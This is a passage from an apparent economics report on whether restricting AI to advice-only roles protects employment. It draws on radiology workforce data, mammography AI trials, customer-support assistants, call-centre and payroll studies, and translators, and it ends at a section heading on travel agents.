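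Training takes five or six years, so a student whom Hinton put off in 2016 would not have been missing from the workforce until about 2022. The counts up to then mostly reflect decisions that students and hospitals made before he spoke. Training posts are a better guide to what hospitals have expected since. The table adds up the posts in diagnostic radiology (reading scans) and interventional radiology (procedures guided by scans) from the national programme that matches medical graduates with hospitals, as listed by AuntMinnie (2026).

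| Year | Posts offered | Posts filled | Posts left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,297 | 1,296 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,325 | 1,323 | 2 |
| 2024 | 1,350 | 1,343 | 7 |
| 2025 | 1,410 | 1,388 | 22 |
| 2026 | 1,477 | 1,442 | 35 |

Hospitals offered 14 percent more radiology posts in 2026 than in 2022 and filled nearly all of them, although Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reported a fall in applicants. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of AI is discouraging students, but one year's fall is weak evidence of that. The growth in posts is also not unique to radiology. Between 2002 and 2025, radiology posts rose by 66 percent and posts in all medical specialties by 89 percent, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*.

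Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before, according to a survey by the medical news company Medscape that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the researcher Deena Mousa gives a lower average of $520,000 and a 48 percent rise since 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over those years, so the real gain was closer to 10 percent.

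The recruitment platform RadBoard counted 7,469 open radiologist positions in May 2026. RadBoard collects listings from more than a dozen job boards, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*, so it may count some positions twice. But 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days, which suggests a real shortage. Part of the hiring replaces radiologists who left. The share leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022, according to the ACR. In a workforce of 38,000, that means over 500 more departures a year than at the 2014 rate.

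### Advice that did not help

For much of this period the software was not good enough to replace anyone. The oldest example is computer-aided detection for mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. The software marked suspicious areas and the radiologist decided what to do about them, so it was advice-only AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998. From 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it, and by 2010 they were using it on about 74 percent of American mammograms.

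The software was a disappointment. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics in three states. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors carried out 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer. Research on double reading found that having a second radiologist read every mammogram caught more cancers and slightly reduced the number of women called back for further tests. The software caught no more cancers and raised callbacks by 10 percent. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

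Radiologists also relied on the software when it marked nothing. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who read mammograms with its prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group who read the same films without it found 68 percent. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, apparently because many readers took the absence of a mark to mean the film was clear. A hospital could not safely have used such software to shorten the radiologist's reading, and the software's false alarms added work.

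Later models learn from large collections of labelled scans and do much better in tests. But most of those in use by 2025 looked for a single condition in a single kind of image. Mousa counts more than 700 radiology models with FDA clearance, of which about 60 percent dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, three conditions that account for a minority of American scans. A model's accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital, and one radiologist told Mousa about software that labelled surgical staples as bleeding. A 2024 investigation estimated that 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. Employers did not seem to be hiring with AI in mind either, since 82.4 percent of the job listings RadBoard examined did not mention it.

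Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes the growth in radiologists to their work with AI, which made them more effective and so more in demand. This is hard to believe, because about half of radiologists were not using AI in 2024. But such limited use also counts against the opposite explanation, that legal restrictions on AI protected radiologists' jobs. Even if the law had let hospitals use this software without a radiologist, they would have had little work to give it.

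### Reading is only part of the job

Radiologists also do much besides reading images. A 2012 study that Mousa cites followed staff radiologists at three hospitals and found that they spent 36 percent of their time reading images and the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching trainees and reviewing requests for imaging.

This limits how much of radiologists' time image-reading software can save. If it halved the time these radiologists spent reading, and nothing else changed, their hospitals would need 18 percent fewer radiologist hours. Even software that read every image perfectly without a radiologist would leave 64 percent of the hours.

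AI could remove a much larger share of the work for some radiologists. Many now work remotely, reading images for most of the shift and seldom speaking to a patient. Jeff Chang, a former radiologist who co-founded the software company Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night. Halving the reading time in a job like that could remove close to half the work.

The time saved does not automatically go to other duties. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that doctors simply expand the time they spend on their remaining tasks, and Gans and Goldfarb assume the same of the technician who repairs more carefully. This holds only if hospitals want more consultation and teaching than they get now and are willing to pay for it.

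### Faster reading and more scans

Radiologists had already been through one large jump in productivity when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, productivity rose by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs as a result. In the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients grew by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

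Doctors probably ordered more scans because the results came back sooner. Patients rarely pay the radiologist's fee themselves, so a lower cost per scan would not have saved them money, but they did get results faster. For patients sent home from emergency departments, the median time to an X-ray report fell from 76 hours before digitisation to 38 hours after it. Whole-body CT, which doctors once kept for exceptional trauma cases, became common.

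The 60 percent rise doesn't measure how strongly demand responded, because scanners also became faster in those years and some of the extra scans would have happened even with film. A rise of that size also wouldn't have protected every kind of work. If X-rays grew by 60 percent while radiologists became 27 percent more productive, the hours spent on X-rays rose by about a quarter. If CT had grown by only 60 percent, with productivity up 98 percent, the hours spent on CT would have fallen by about a fifth.

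Demand has kept rising since AI arrived. Radiology caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, who attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make imaging cheaper and faster. That part was probably small, because few radiologists used AI. An ageing population and wider health insurance would have raised the number of scans anyway.

The ACR also reports that imaging volumes have grown faster than the number of radiologists. Each radiologist therefore handles more scans, and labour per scan has fallen. Some of that fall may reflect radiologists working harder rather than more efficiently, since they complain of burnout and more of them are leaving. In either case, employment grew because the growth in volume outweighed the fall in labour per scan, not because each scan still took as much human time.

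The association's research arm, the Neiman Institute, expects the shortage to last. Applied Radiology's *Studies Shed Light on Future Radiologist Workforce Shortage* reports the institute's projections that between 2023 and 2055 the number of radiologists will rise by 25.7 percent if no training posts are added, and imaging use will rise by 16.9 to 26.9 percent, depending on the type of scan. If radiologists keep leaving the profession at the rate they have since the pandemic, the workforce will grow by only 20.9 percent. The imaging projection is based on population change and assumes that each person will have as many scans as now, so it doesn't account for any effect of cheaper or faster reading.

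### Who may read a scan

American rules have meanwhile kept a radiologist involved in nearly every case. The FDA treats imaging software as either assistive or autonomous. Assistive software may sort, measure or mark images, but a licensed doctor must read the scan and sign the report. Its maker only has to show that it performs as well as tools already on the market. Autonomous software can report without a doctor, but its maker must also prove that it will reject any scan it cannot read reliably, such as a blurred image or one from an unusual scanner.

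IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, is one of the few products cleared for autonomous use. It may examine only adults who have not already been diagnosed with that damage. It needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and if glare or poor focus spoils them, it must refer the patient to a specialist. Developers who retrain a model need new approval, so the products on sale tend to lag behind what the technology can do.

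Payment and insurance make it expensive to let machines act, even though the FDA does not forbid it. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. Malpractice insurers often cover only interpretations that a doctor has reviewed, and one insurer, Berkley, has a clause it calls an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers worry that a single software fault could harm many patients before anyone noticed. The company behind IDx-DR dealt with this by promising to compensate clinics for the software's errors, provided the clinics use it exactly as directed.

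A hospital that let software read scans alone would usually lose the fee and carry the legal risk itself. These payment and liability rules protect radiologists whether or not their reading improves the result. But the rules only cover who signs off on a scan. They do not limit how many scans one person may read, whereas cytotechnologists have a daily slide limit.

### How much of the growth can the limit to advice explain?

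The rules were in force throughout the decade, but the software was also weak, radiologists' work was varied and demand was rising, so the growth in the number of radiologists does not show which of these factors caused it. A rough calculation can indicate how much the rules might have mattered.

Suppose the law had let software read scans without a radiologist, and hospitals had used it for a quarter of all American scans by 2023. If reading takes 36 percent of radiologists' time, this would have removed 9 percent of their work, and the workforce would have grown by about 7 percent between 2014 and 2023 instead of 17 percent. Software would have had to read about 41 percent of scans alone to stop the growth altogether.

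The software of those years very probably could not have taken over enough scans to cancel the growth, since most models looked for one condition each and covered a minority of scans. Hospitals with unfilled posts would also have used the spare hours to cover those posts before dismissing anyone. The estimate depends on reading being 36 percent of the job. If reading were the whole job, software would have needed to take over only 15 percent of scans to cancel the growth.

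Restricting AI to advice probably explains little of the growth in the number of radiologists up to 2023, mainly because AI could have done little of their work on its own anyway. Rising demand explains much more. The restriction could matter much more once software can reliably read a large share of scans, and in breast screening software is getting close to that.

### The Swedish trial

The best evidence that AI can replace radiologists' work comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, as is standard in European screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either double reading or reading with AI support.

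In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 readings in the AI group (1.15 per woman) and 109,692 in the other group (2.07 per woman), a reduction of 44.2 percent. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by a European expert panel, cites a study without random assignment in which AI cut reading work by 34 percent.

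Fewer readings could have let more cancers through. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how many interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, the women had over two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial aimed to show that AI support was no worse, and it did. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without it, and the rate of false alarms was about the same.

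The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Other programmes may therefore get different results. Many Swedish regions have already started using the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

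The 44 percent reduction was in readings, not in hours or jobs. Most of the eliminated readings were second readings of low-risk mammograms, which probably take less time to read than difficult ones. If each took a minute, the 48,444 readings saved would come to about 800 hours, roughly half a year's work for one radiologist. Sweden is also short of breast radiologists, so hospitals have plenty of other work for them.

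The saving also depended on having two readers. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, so the same method would save no readings there. South Korea also uses single reading. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a South Korean study in which AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8 percent, but there was no second reader for the software to replace.

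Jessie Gommers, first author of the 2026 results, said the findings do not support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram. That is a large reduction from the previous two, and an advice-only rule would allow it. Such a rule would require at least one reading per woman, and the average in MASAI was already down to 1.15. As with cervical smears, cheaper reading would not bring in many more cases.

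### Software that drafts the report

Outside screening, software that writes the radiologist's report may bring a larger saving. Earlier tools marked a spot for the radiologist to review and write up. Newer ones process the whole image and draft many of the findings. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the FDA had authorised none of the newer tools, but that radiology practices were already using them in research studies.

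The FDA has given several of these products a "breakthrough" designation, which brings closer contact with the agency and a faster review but not permission to sell. Cognita received one in March and Aidoc in June, and Harrison.ai announced its own in late November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology Reporting* (2026). These products are advisory. For example, Aidoc's First Read drafts text for chest X-rays and leaves final approval to the radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*.

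Cognita's software made reading chest X-rays 18 percent more efficient in the company's own preliminary data (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). If this means 18 percent more X-rays an hour, each one takes about 15 percent less time. Cognita's owner, Radiology Partners, is a large radiology practice that would benefit directly from needing fewer hours per scan. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that radiologists would check and edit drafts instead of dictating whole reports.

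How much time that saves depends on how good the drafts are. Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten such models, finds that they are weak at measuring and locating abnormalities and sometimes report findings that aren't there. Many older tools failed because radiologists had to double-check so many alerts that they lost time. Elad Walach, who heads Aidoc, said that drafts of simple cases, or drafts that radiologists don't trust, bring no benefit.

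If the drafts become reliable, an advice-only rule will do little to protect radiologists' jobs from them. Drafting software that halved the reading time for every scan would save as many hours as autonomous software that read half of all scans, assuming scans of similar difficulty. The rule would forbid only the autonomous software.

*Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) warns of a separate risk for trainees, who may never develop some of the skills they need to notice AI's mistakes if they have its help from the start. Wu suggests that trainees interpret an image before seeing the software's answer. That would preserve some of the learning, but it would also reduce the time savings for which hospitals bought the software.

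### Reading without a radiologist

Some American hospital executives would like to drop the requirement for a radiologist. Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the country's largest public hospital system. On 25 March 2026 he told a panel of fellow executives that, if they were ready to take on the regulations, "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system*, Katz suggested that AI read mammograms first and that radiologists check only the abnormal ones. He expected "major savings". Sandra Scott, who heads One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital with tight margins, said this would be "a game-changer".

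David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center network, told the same panel that when his hospitals' AI finds nothing in a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Few such women have breast cancer, so even a reader who passed every mammogram as normal would rarely be wrong. In the double-reading group in MASAI, that reader would have been wrong about 67 times in 10,000, counting cancers found at screening or in the next two years. The rate Lubarsky gave is far lower, but the comparison is loose without knowing how long Westchester followed its patients.

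Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings "would immediately result in patient harm and death" and that hospitals are happy to cut costs even if it harms patients. Both he and the executives have a financial interest in the question. He may well be right about scans in general, given how unevenly the software has performed, but the evidence on screening mammograms is against him. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. One AI system and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists.

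Katz's remarks are the clearest sign so far that restricting AI to advice now protects some radiologists' jobs, since a large employer says it would use fewer radiologists if the rules allowed. But he did not estimate how many jobs would be lost, and screening mammograms are only a small part of radiology.

European regulators have already allowed AI to act alone in one narrow setting. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced that its software had been certified to report clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist. According to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026), this was the first such clearance for breast screening anywhere. The certification covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, and at least one radiologist must read every examination the software does not clear. Vara says about 97 percent of screening mammograms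 turn out to be normal, though the software will presumably pass some of those to a radiologist. The company's best-known study tested a different way of using the product, so it is weaker evidence for letting the software work alone.

Autonomous software that cleared half of mammograms would save radiologists far more work than MASAI's method only if programmes also gave up the second reader for the rest. If two radiologists read each remaining mammogram, the average would be one reading per woman, only slightly below the 1.15 in MASAI, where a person read every mammogram. With a single reader, the average would fall to 0.5.

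In the United States, new AI products are still designed to assist radiologists. In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which detects and locates suspected abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). If New York changed its regulations as Katz wants, his hospitals could read normal mammograms without a radiologist, but Medicare would stop paying for those readings because its payment rule is federal.

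## What has happened to employment where generative AI assists workers?

Generative AI, which produces text or code on request, has brought machine advice into far more offices than expert systems did. Researchers can also follow its effects in payroll and tax records, whereas most of the evidence about American Express and Digital came from the companies themselves.

### An assistant for customer-support agents

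*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines, answering technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. An AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 read each conversation and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and could use, edit or ignore them. The developers had trained the assistant on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

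The company introduced the assistant mainly in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Because the company had a limited budget and only two people to run training sessions, agents on the same team started using the assistant at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's results before and after getting access with those of agents without it, adjusting for the month and each agent's time in the job.

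Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. Their chats, which had averaged 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter on average, and they handled more chats at once. Customers were about as satisfied as before.

Less skilled and less experienced agents gained most, resolving 30 percent more problems an hour. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most experienced agents gained little, and the quality of the best agents' chats fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, also found signs that assistance can disrupt the work of top performers.

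Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on the company's overall demand for labour, so their results don't measure how many agents it wanted to employ. They calculate that it could have handled the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer working hours, but they also note that shorter waits and better answers might lead more customers to ask for help. Customers seldom pay for each question, so any growth in demand would have to come from better service rather than a lower price, much as faster results brought radiologists more scans.

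Among agents with less than six months' experience, access to the assistant was associated with a 40 percent reduction in departures, from about 25 in every 100 agents to about 15. This estimate is less certain than the others because managers may have given access to agents they expected to stay. Fewer departures may reflect better working conditions, but they also mean fewer vacancies. The company would have to replace about ten fewer of every 100 new agents, even if it cut no posts.

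High turnover also lets an employer reduce its workforce without dismissing anyone. Industry estimates suggest that about 60 percent of American contact-centre agents leave each year. At that rate, a centre that needed 12 percent fewer people could make the reduction in under three months by not replacing those who left.

### Call centre employment

Global call centre headcount has fallen 5.3 percent from its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. The latest eight quarterly readings were each lower than a year earlier, the only such declines among 70 readings since 2009.

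The decline in call-centre employment started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has kept growing, so a general slump in office hiring probably doesn't explain the change. Among call-centre workers in these countries who change jobs, half move to other jobs in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent move to better-paid fields such as technical support and software.

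These figures combine the effects of advice and action, because companies use both assistants that help human agents and chatbots that answer customers directly. If assistants had saved every call centre 12 percent of its hours, and call volumes had not changed, headcount could have fallen more than twice as far as it did. Chatbots could have had the same effect by settling one call in eight without a human agent. The head of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent, which suggests employers expect much of the future saving to come from action.

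The global total also combines countries with different trends. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, although entry-level openings are a concern, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Jamaica's outsourcing employment fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000. The head of the industry association blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers in Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). The association has an interest in playing down AI's role, but the hurricane is a plausible cause of job losses.

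An AI that only advises workers can still move jobs from one country to another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant made agents' English clearer and more like a native speaker's, especially in the Philippines. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. An American agent could therefore lose work to a Filipino agent with an AI assistant, even if the worldwide number of agents stayed the same.

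### Automation and augmentation in American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them. It covers several hundred occupations, using ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. It ranks the occupations by how much of their work generative AI could help with or do, and divides them into five groups.

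One study found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in its sample rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the other three groups, and the gap had widened from 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay had hardly changed.

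Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used the Anthropic Economic Index to find out whether the kind of AI use mattered. The index matches conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to tasks in the US government's occupational database. Claude also classifies each conversation as "automative" if AI does the task for the user, "augmentative" if it helps the user do the task, or neither. A request for a finished press release would normally count as automation, and a request for comments on a draft as augmentation. Each occupation then gets one score for automation and another for augmentation.

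The table shows how many percentage points faster or slower employment grew in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on each measure. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between an occupation's score and the average. The estimates account for both scores and overall Claude use together.

| Age | Automation, March 2025 index | Augmentation, March 2025 index | Automation, later indexes | Augmentation, later indexes |
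|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 | −8.4 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 | −4.1 | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −0.4 | +1.4 |

Young workers' employment fared worse in occupations where people tended to hand whole tasks to AI. Where AI assisted workers instead, it made no clear difference to young workers' employment, since neither estimate (+1.6 and −1.0) can be distinguished from chance. This assistance was associated with slightly faster employment growth only among workers over 40. The results suggest that AI that assists is less harmful to young workers than AI that replaces, but they do not suggest that it creates job openings for them.

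This is weaker evidence for limiting AI to advice than it first appears, because the index counts some advice-only use as automation. The March 2025 figures came only from Claude's consumer app, where the AI mostly returned text to a person. If someone asks for a press release and sends it out unchanged, the AI has only given advice, but the index counts the conversation as automation. A ban on AI taking action would therefore have allowed most of the use associated with fewer young workers.

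The later indexes also include requests from companies' own software, where the answer may take effect without anyone reading it. AI can then act rather than only advise, as coding tools now do when they write and run programs instead of suggesting lines. The link with automation was slightly weaker with these indexes, whereas it might have grown stronger if action were what harmed young workers. However, the later figures still mix the two kinds of use.

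No law limited AI to advice in these occupations, so the scores reflect how people chose to use it. People may delegate some tasks because they are repetitive and easy to describe. Banning delegation in customer service would not change those tasks or make the work resemble an occupation where people already prefer to ask AI for help. The results are therefore better evidence for designing AI around what workers know than for requiring a person to take the last step.

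### Interest rates, timing and other objections

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. Critics have proposed several other causes, and the best known is rising interest rates. American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accepted that interest rates affect employment overall but doubted that they explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. AI can do little of the work in most of the occupations that are most sensitive to rates, such as construction. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changed the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The sensitivity measure predates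 2020 and reflects manufacturing and construction more than office work, so the adjustment may miss some of the effect of rates. However, the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked.

The timing is harder to reconcile with AI as the cause, because young people's employment in exposed occupations started falling, relative to other occupations, well before ChatGPT's release. It boomed early in the pandemic, reaching about 13 points above its earlier level in mid-2020, and then dropped by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had happened by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot have caused them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that if the boom were simply ending, the fall should have stopped at the earlier level, but employment fell another 17 points below it. The end of the boom is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, though it may explain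 the beginning.

Adjusting for education weakens the result most. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap to about 9 points. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

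The ADP sample may also overstate the decline. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in ADP's records but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large official survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources closely match for professional, information and financial services, with gaps above 20 points in both. They differ most for education, health and public administration. The evidence for a decline among young office workers is therefore fairly strong, but the 19 percent figure may not apply to the whole country.

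The index used to sort occupations by users' behaviour records what people ask Claude, not what employers do, so a student's homework question about programming can count towards software developers' scores. The two groups of occupations with the lowest augmentation scores also hardly appear in the data, averaging 0.01 and 0.09 percent of conversations per occupation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen got similar results when they left out rarely mentioned occupations. They also argue that rival explanations such as interest rates and remote work would not predict a decline that follows automation scores so closely and is so steadily smaller for older workers.

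### Why help for beginners can reduce junior hiring

AI assistance improves beginners' work the most, yet employers are hiring fewer beginners. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) offers a model in which both are true. AI takes over some of junior staff's simple tasks and makes them faster at the rest. If a firm has little use for extra junior work without more senior work to go with it, both changes reduce the number of juniors it needs.

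Suppose a law firm has 1,300 contracts to review each month and each junior reviews 50, so it employs 26 juniors. If an assistant makes them 30 percent faster, the same gain as for the less skilled support agents, each junior can review 65 contracts and the firm needs only 20 juniors, even though the assistant only gives advice. The partners' jobs are unaffected because the assistant doesn't speed up their work.

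Juniors could make up for this by taking over some of their seniors' tasks, which is roughly what Autor hopes AI will allow. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of this shift in job advertisements. In advertisements for junior posts at firms that had adopted generative AI, tasks exposed to AI became rarer, but tasks typical of senior staff did not become noticeably more common.

One study relies mainly on the online résumés of about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work or operate it. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. Junior employment at these firms followed the same trend as elsewhere until the end of 2022, then fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters. Senior employment showed no such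 change in trend. The decline came mainly from slower hiring, and existing junior staff became less likely to leave.

Firms that adopt generative AI are larger than other firms and might have reacted differently to rising interest rates. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested this using past changes in monetary policy and found no evidence that junior employment at adopting firms was more sensitive to them. Their measure of adoption misses firms whose employees use chatbots without an official project, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

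The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is surprisingly early for firms to have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers may have cut back on hiring for work they expected AI to do soon, though they cannot test this with their data. If they are right, a ban on AI action might protect some junior jobs by changing employers' expectations, even before it prevented any automation. But employers who expected good AI advice to make juniors much faster would still have reason to hire fewer of them.

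### Chatbot users in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on jobs in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, customer-support staff, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and employment up to December 2024. Chatbots at that time mostly wrote text for a person to use, so this is probably the closest thing to a study of advice-only AI across many jobs.

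Danish workers who used chatbots had about the same changes in earnings and hours as similar workers who did not, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Compared with other workplaces, those that encouraged chatbot use did not cut jobs or change whom they hired. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI did fall in Denmark, as in the United States, but firms that had adopted chatbots were not responsible for the Danish decline. This casts serious doubt on the claim that AI caused the American decline.

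Most users (85 percent) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, which supports Gans and Goldfarb's assumption about workers who get help with part of a job. Among users whose employers actively promoted chatbots, about 17 percent had taken on work that did not exist before, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use.

The time savings were also small for most workers. Even where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and provided training, only 28 percent of workers used them every day and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. An employer has little reason to reorganise its staff around such small savings, and two years may be too short to see the effect of larger ones. Comparing workplaces can also miss changes that affect them all. If firms with chatbots won customers from firms without them, the firms without them could lose jobs while the others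 stayed the same size.

Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots kept their young staff, while American firms that recruited AI integrators hired fewer young workers. One possible reason is that encouraging chatbots mostly gives workers help, whereas a firm that hires someone to build AI into its operations may be handing over whole tasks. If so, the contrast supports the view that assistance is less harmful to employment than automation. But the studies also differ in country, period and size of firm, and an integrator may just install better assistants. Neither country had a rule confining AI to advice, so the contrast cannot show whether such a rule would make the American firms behave like the Danish workplaces.

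### Translators who edit machine drafts

Translation has a longer history of people correcting a machine's work. In post-editing, software translates a text and a translator corrects it before the client receives it. The software only produces a draft, as speech recognition does for medical transcriptionists.

In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local labour markets in the United States and found that translators' employment grew more slowly where people took up Google Translate faster. As with call centres, the slower growth combines two effects. Some translators now edit machine drafts, which takes less time per text, and some former clients read the machine translation instead of hiring a translator. A rule requiring a translator to approve every translation would prevent only the second effect.

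Post-editing can also lower pay, because clients often pay by the word and offer less for editing than for translating. For example, a translator who earns 10 cents a word and translates 300 words an hour makes $30 an hour. If editing pays 6 cents a word, the translator must edit 500 words an hour to earn the same, which cuts the hours needed for a given text by 40 percent. At 400 words an hour, the hours fall by only 25 percent, but hourly pay drops to $24.

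## What happens when the advice goes straight to the customer?

The clients who stopped hiring translators and read machine translations instead would not have broken an advice-only rule, because the software supplied a text and they decided what to do with it. Such a rule requires a person to take the last step, but that person can be the customer.

The claim that restricting AI to advice protects employment has a large gap, because many people sell advice for a living. Customers pay lawyers, financial advisers and tax preparers mainly to tell them what to do. A rule that lets AI advise but not act gives these workers very little protection, because AI can still give the advice they sell, and many customers can act on it without help.

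Software that advises a tax preparer still leaves the preparer some work on every return, and lower prices may bring in more returns. If the software advises the taxpayer instead, the preparer does no work on that return. Cheaper software then helps the preparer only if some of its users later want human help.

The table separates advice from action in three trades where customers have had self-service software for decades, or at least since the 2000s.

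| Trade | Software that advises | Software that also acts | What a ban on action would leave to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Lists flights, fares and hotels | Makes the booking | Telephoning the airline or hotel |
| Tax | Works out what to enter on the return | Sends the return to the tax authority | Printing and posting it |
| Investment | Recommends a mix of investments | Buys and sells them | Placing the orders |

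Even this overstates how much a ban would change. A loan officer who clicks "approve" has made the decision, so a traveller who clicks "book" has arguably done the same. Only a strict ban would make the traveller book by telephone.

### Travel agents

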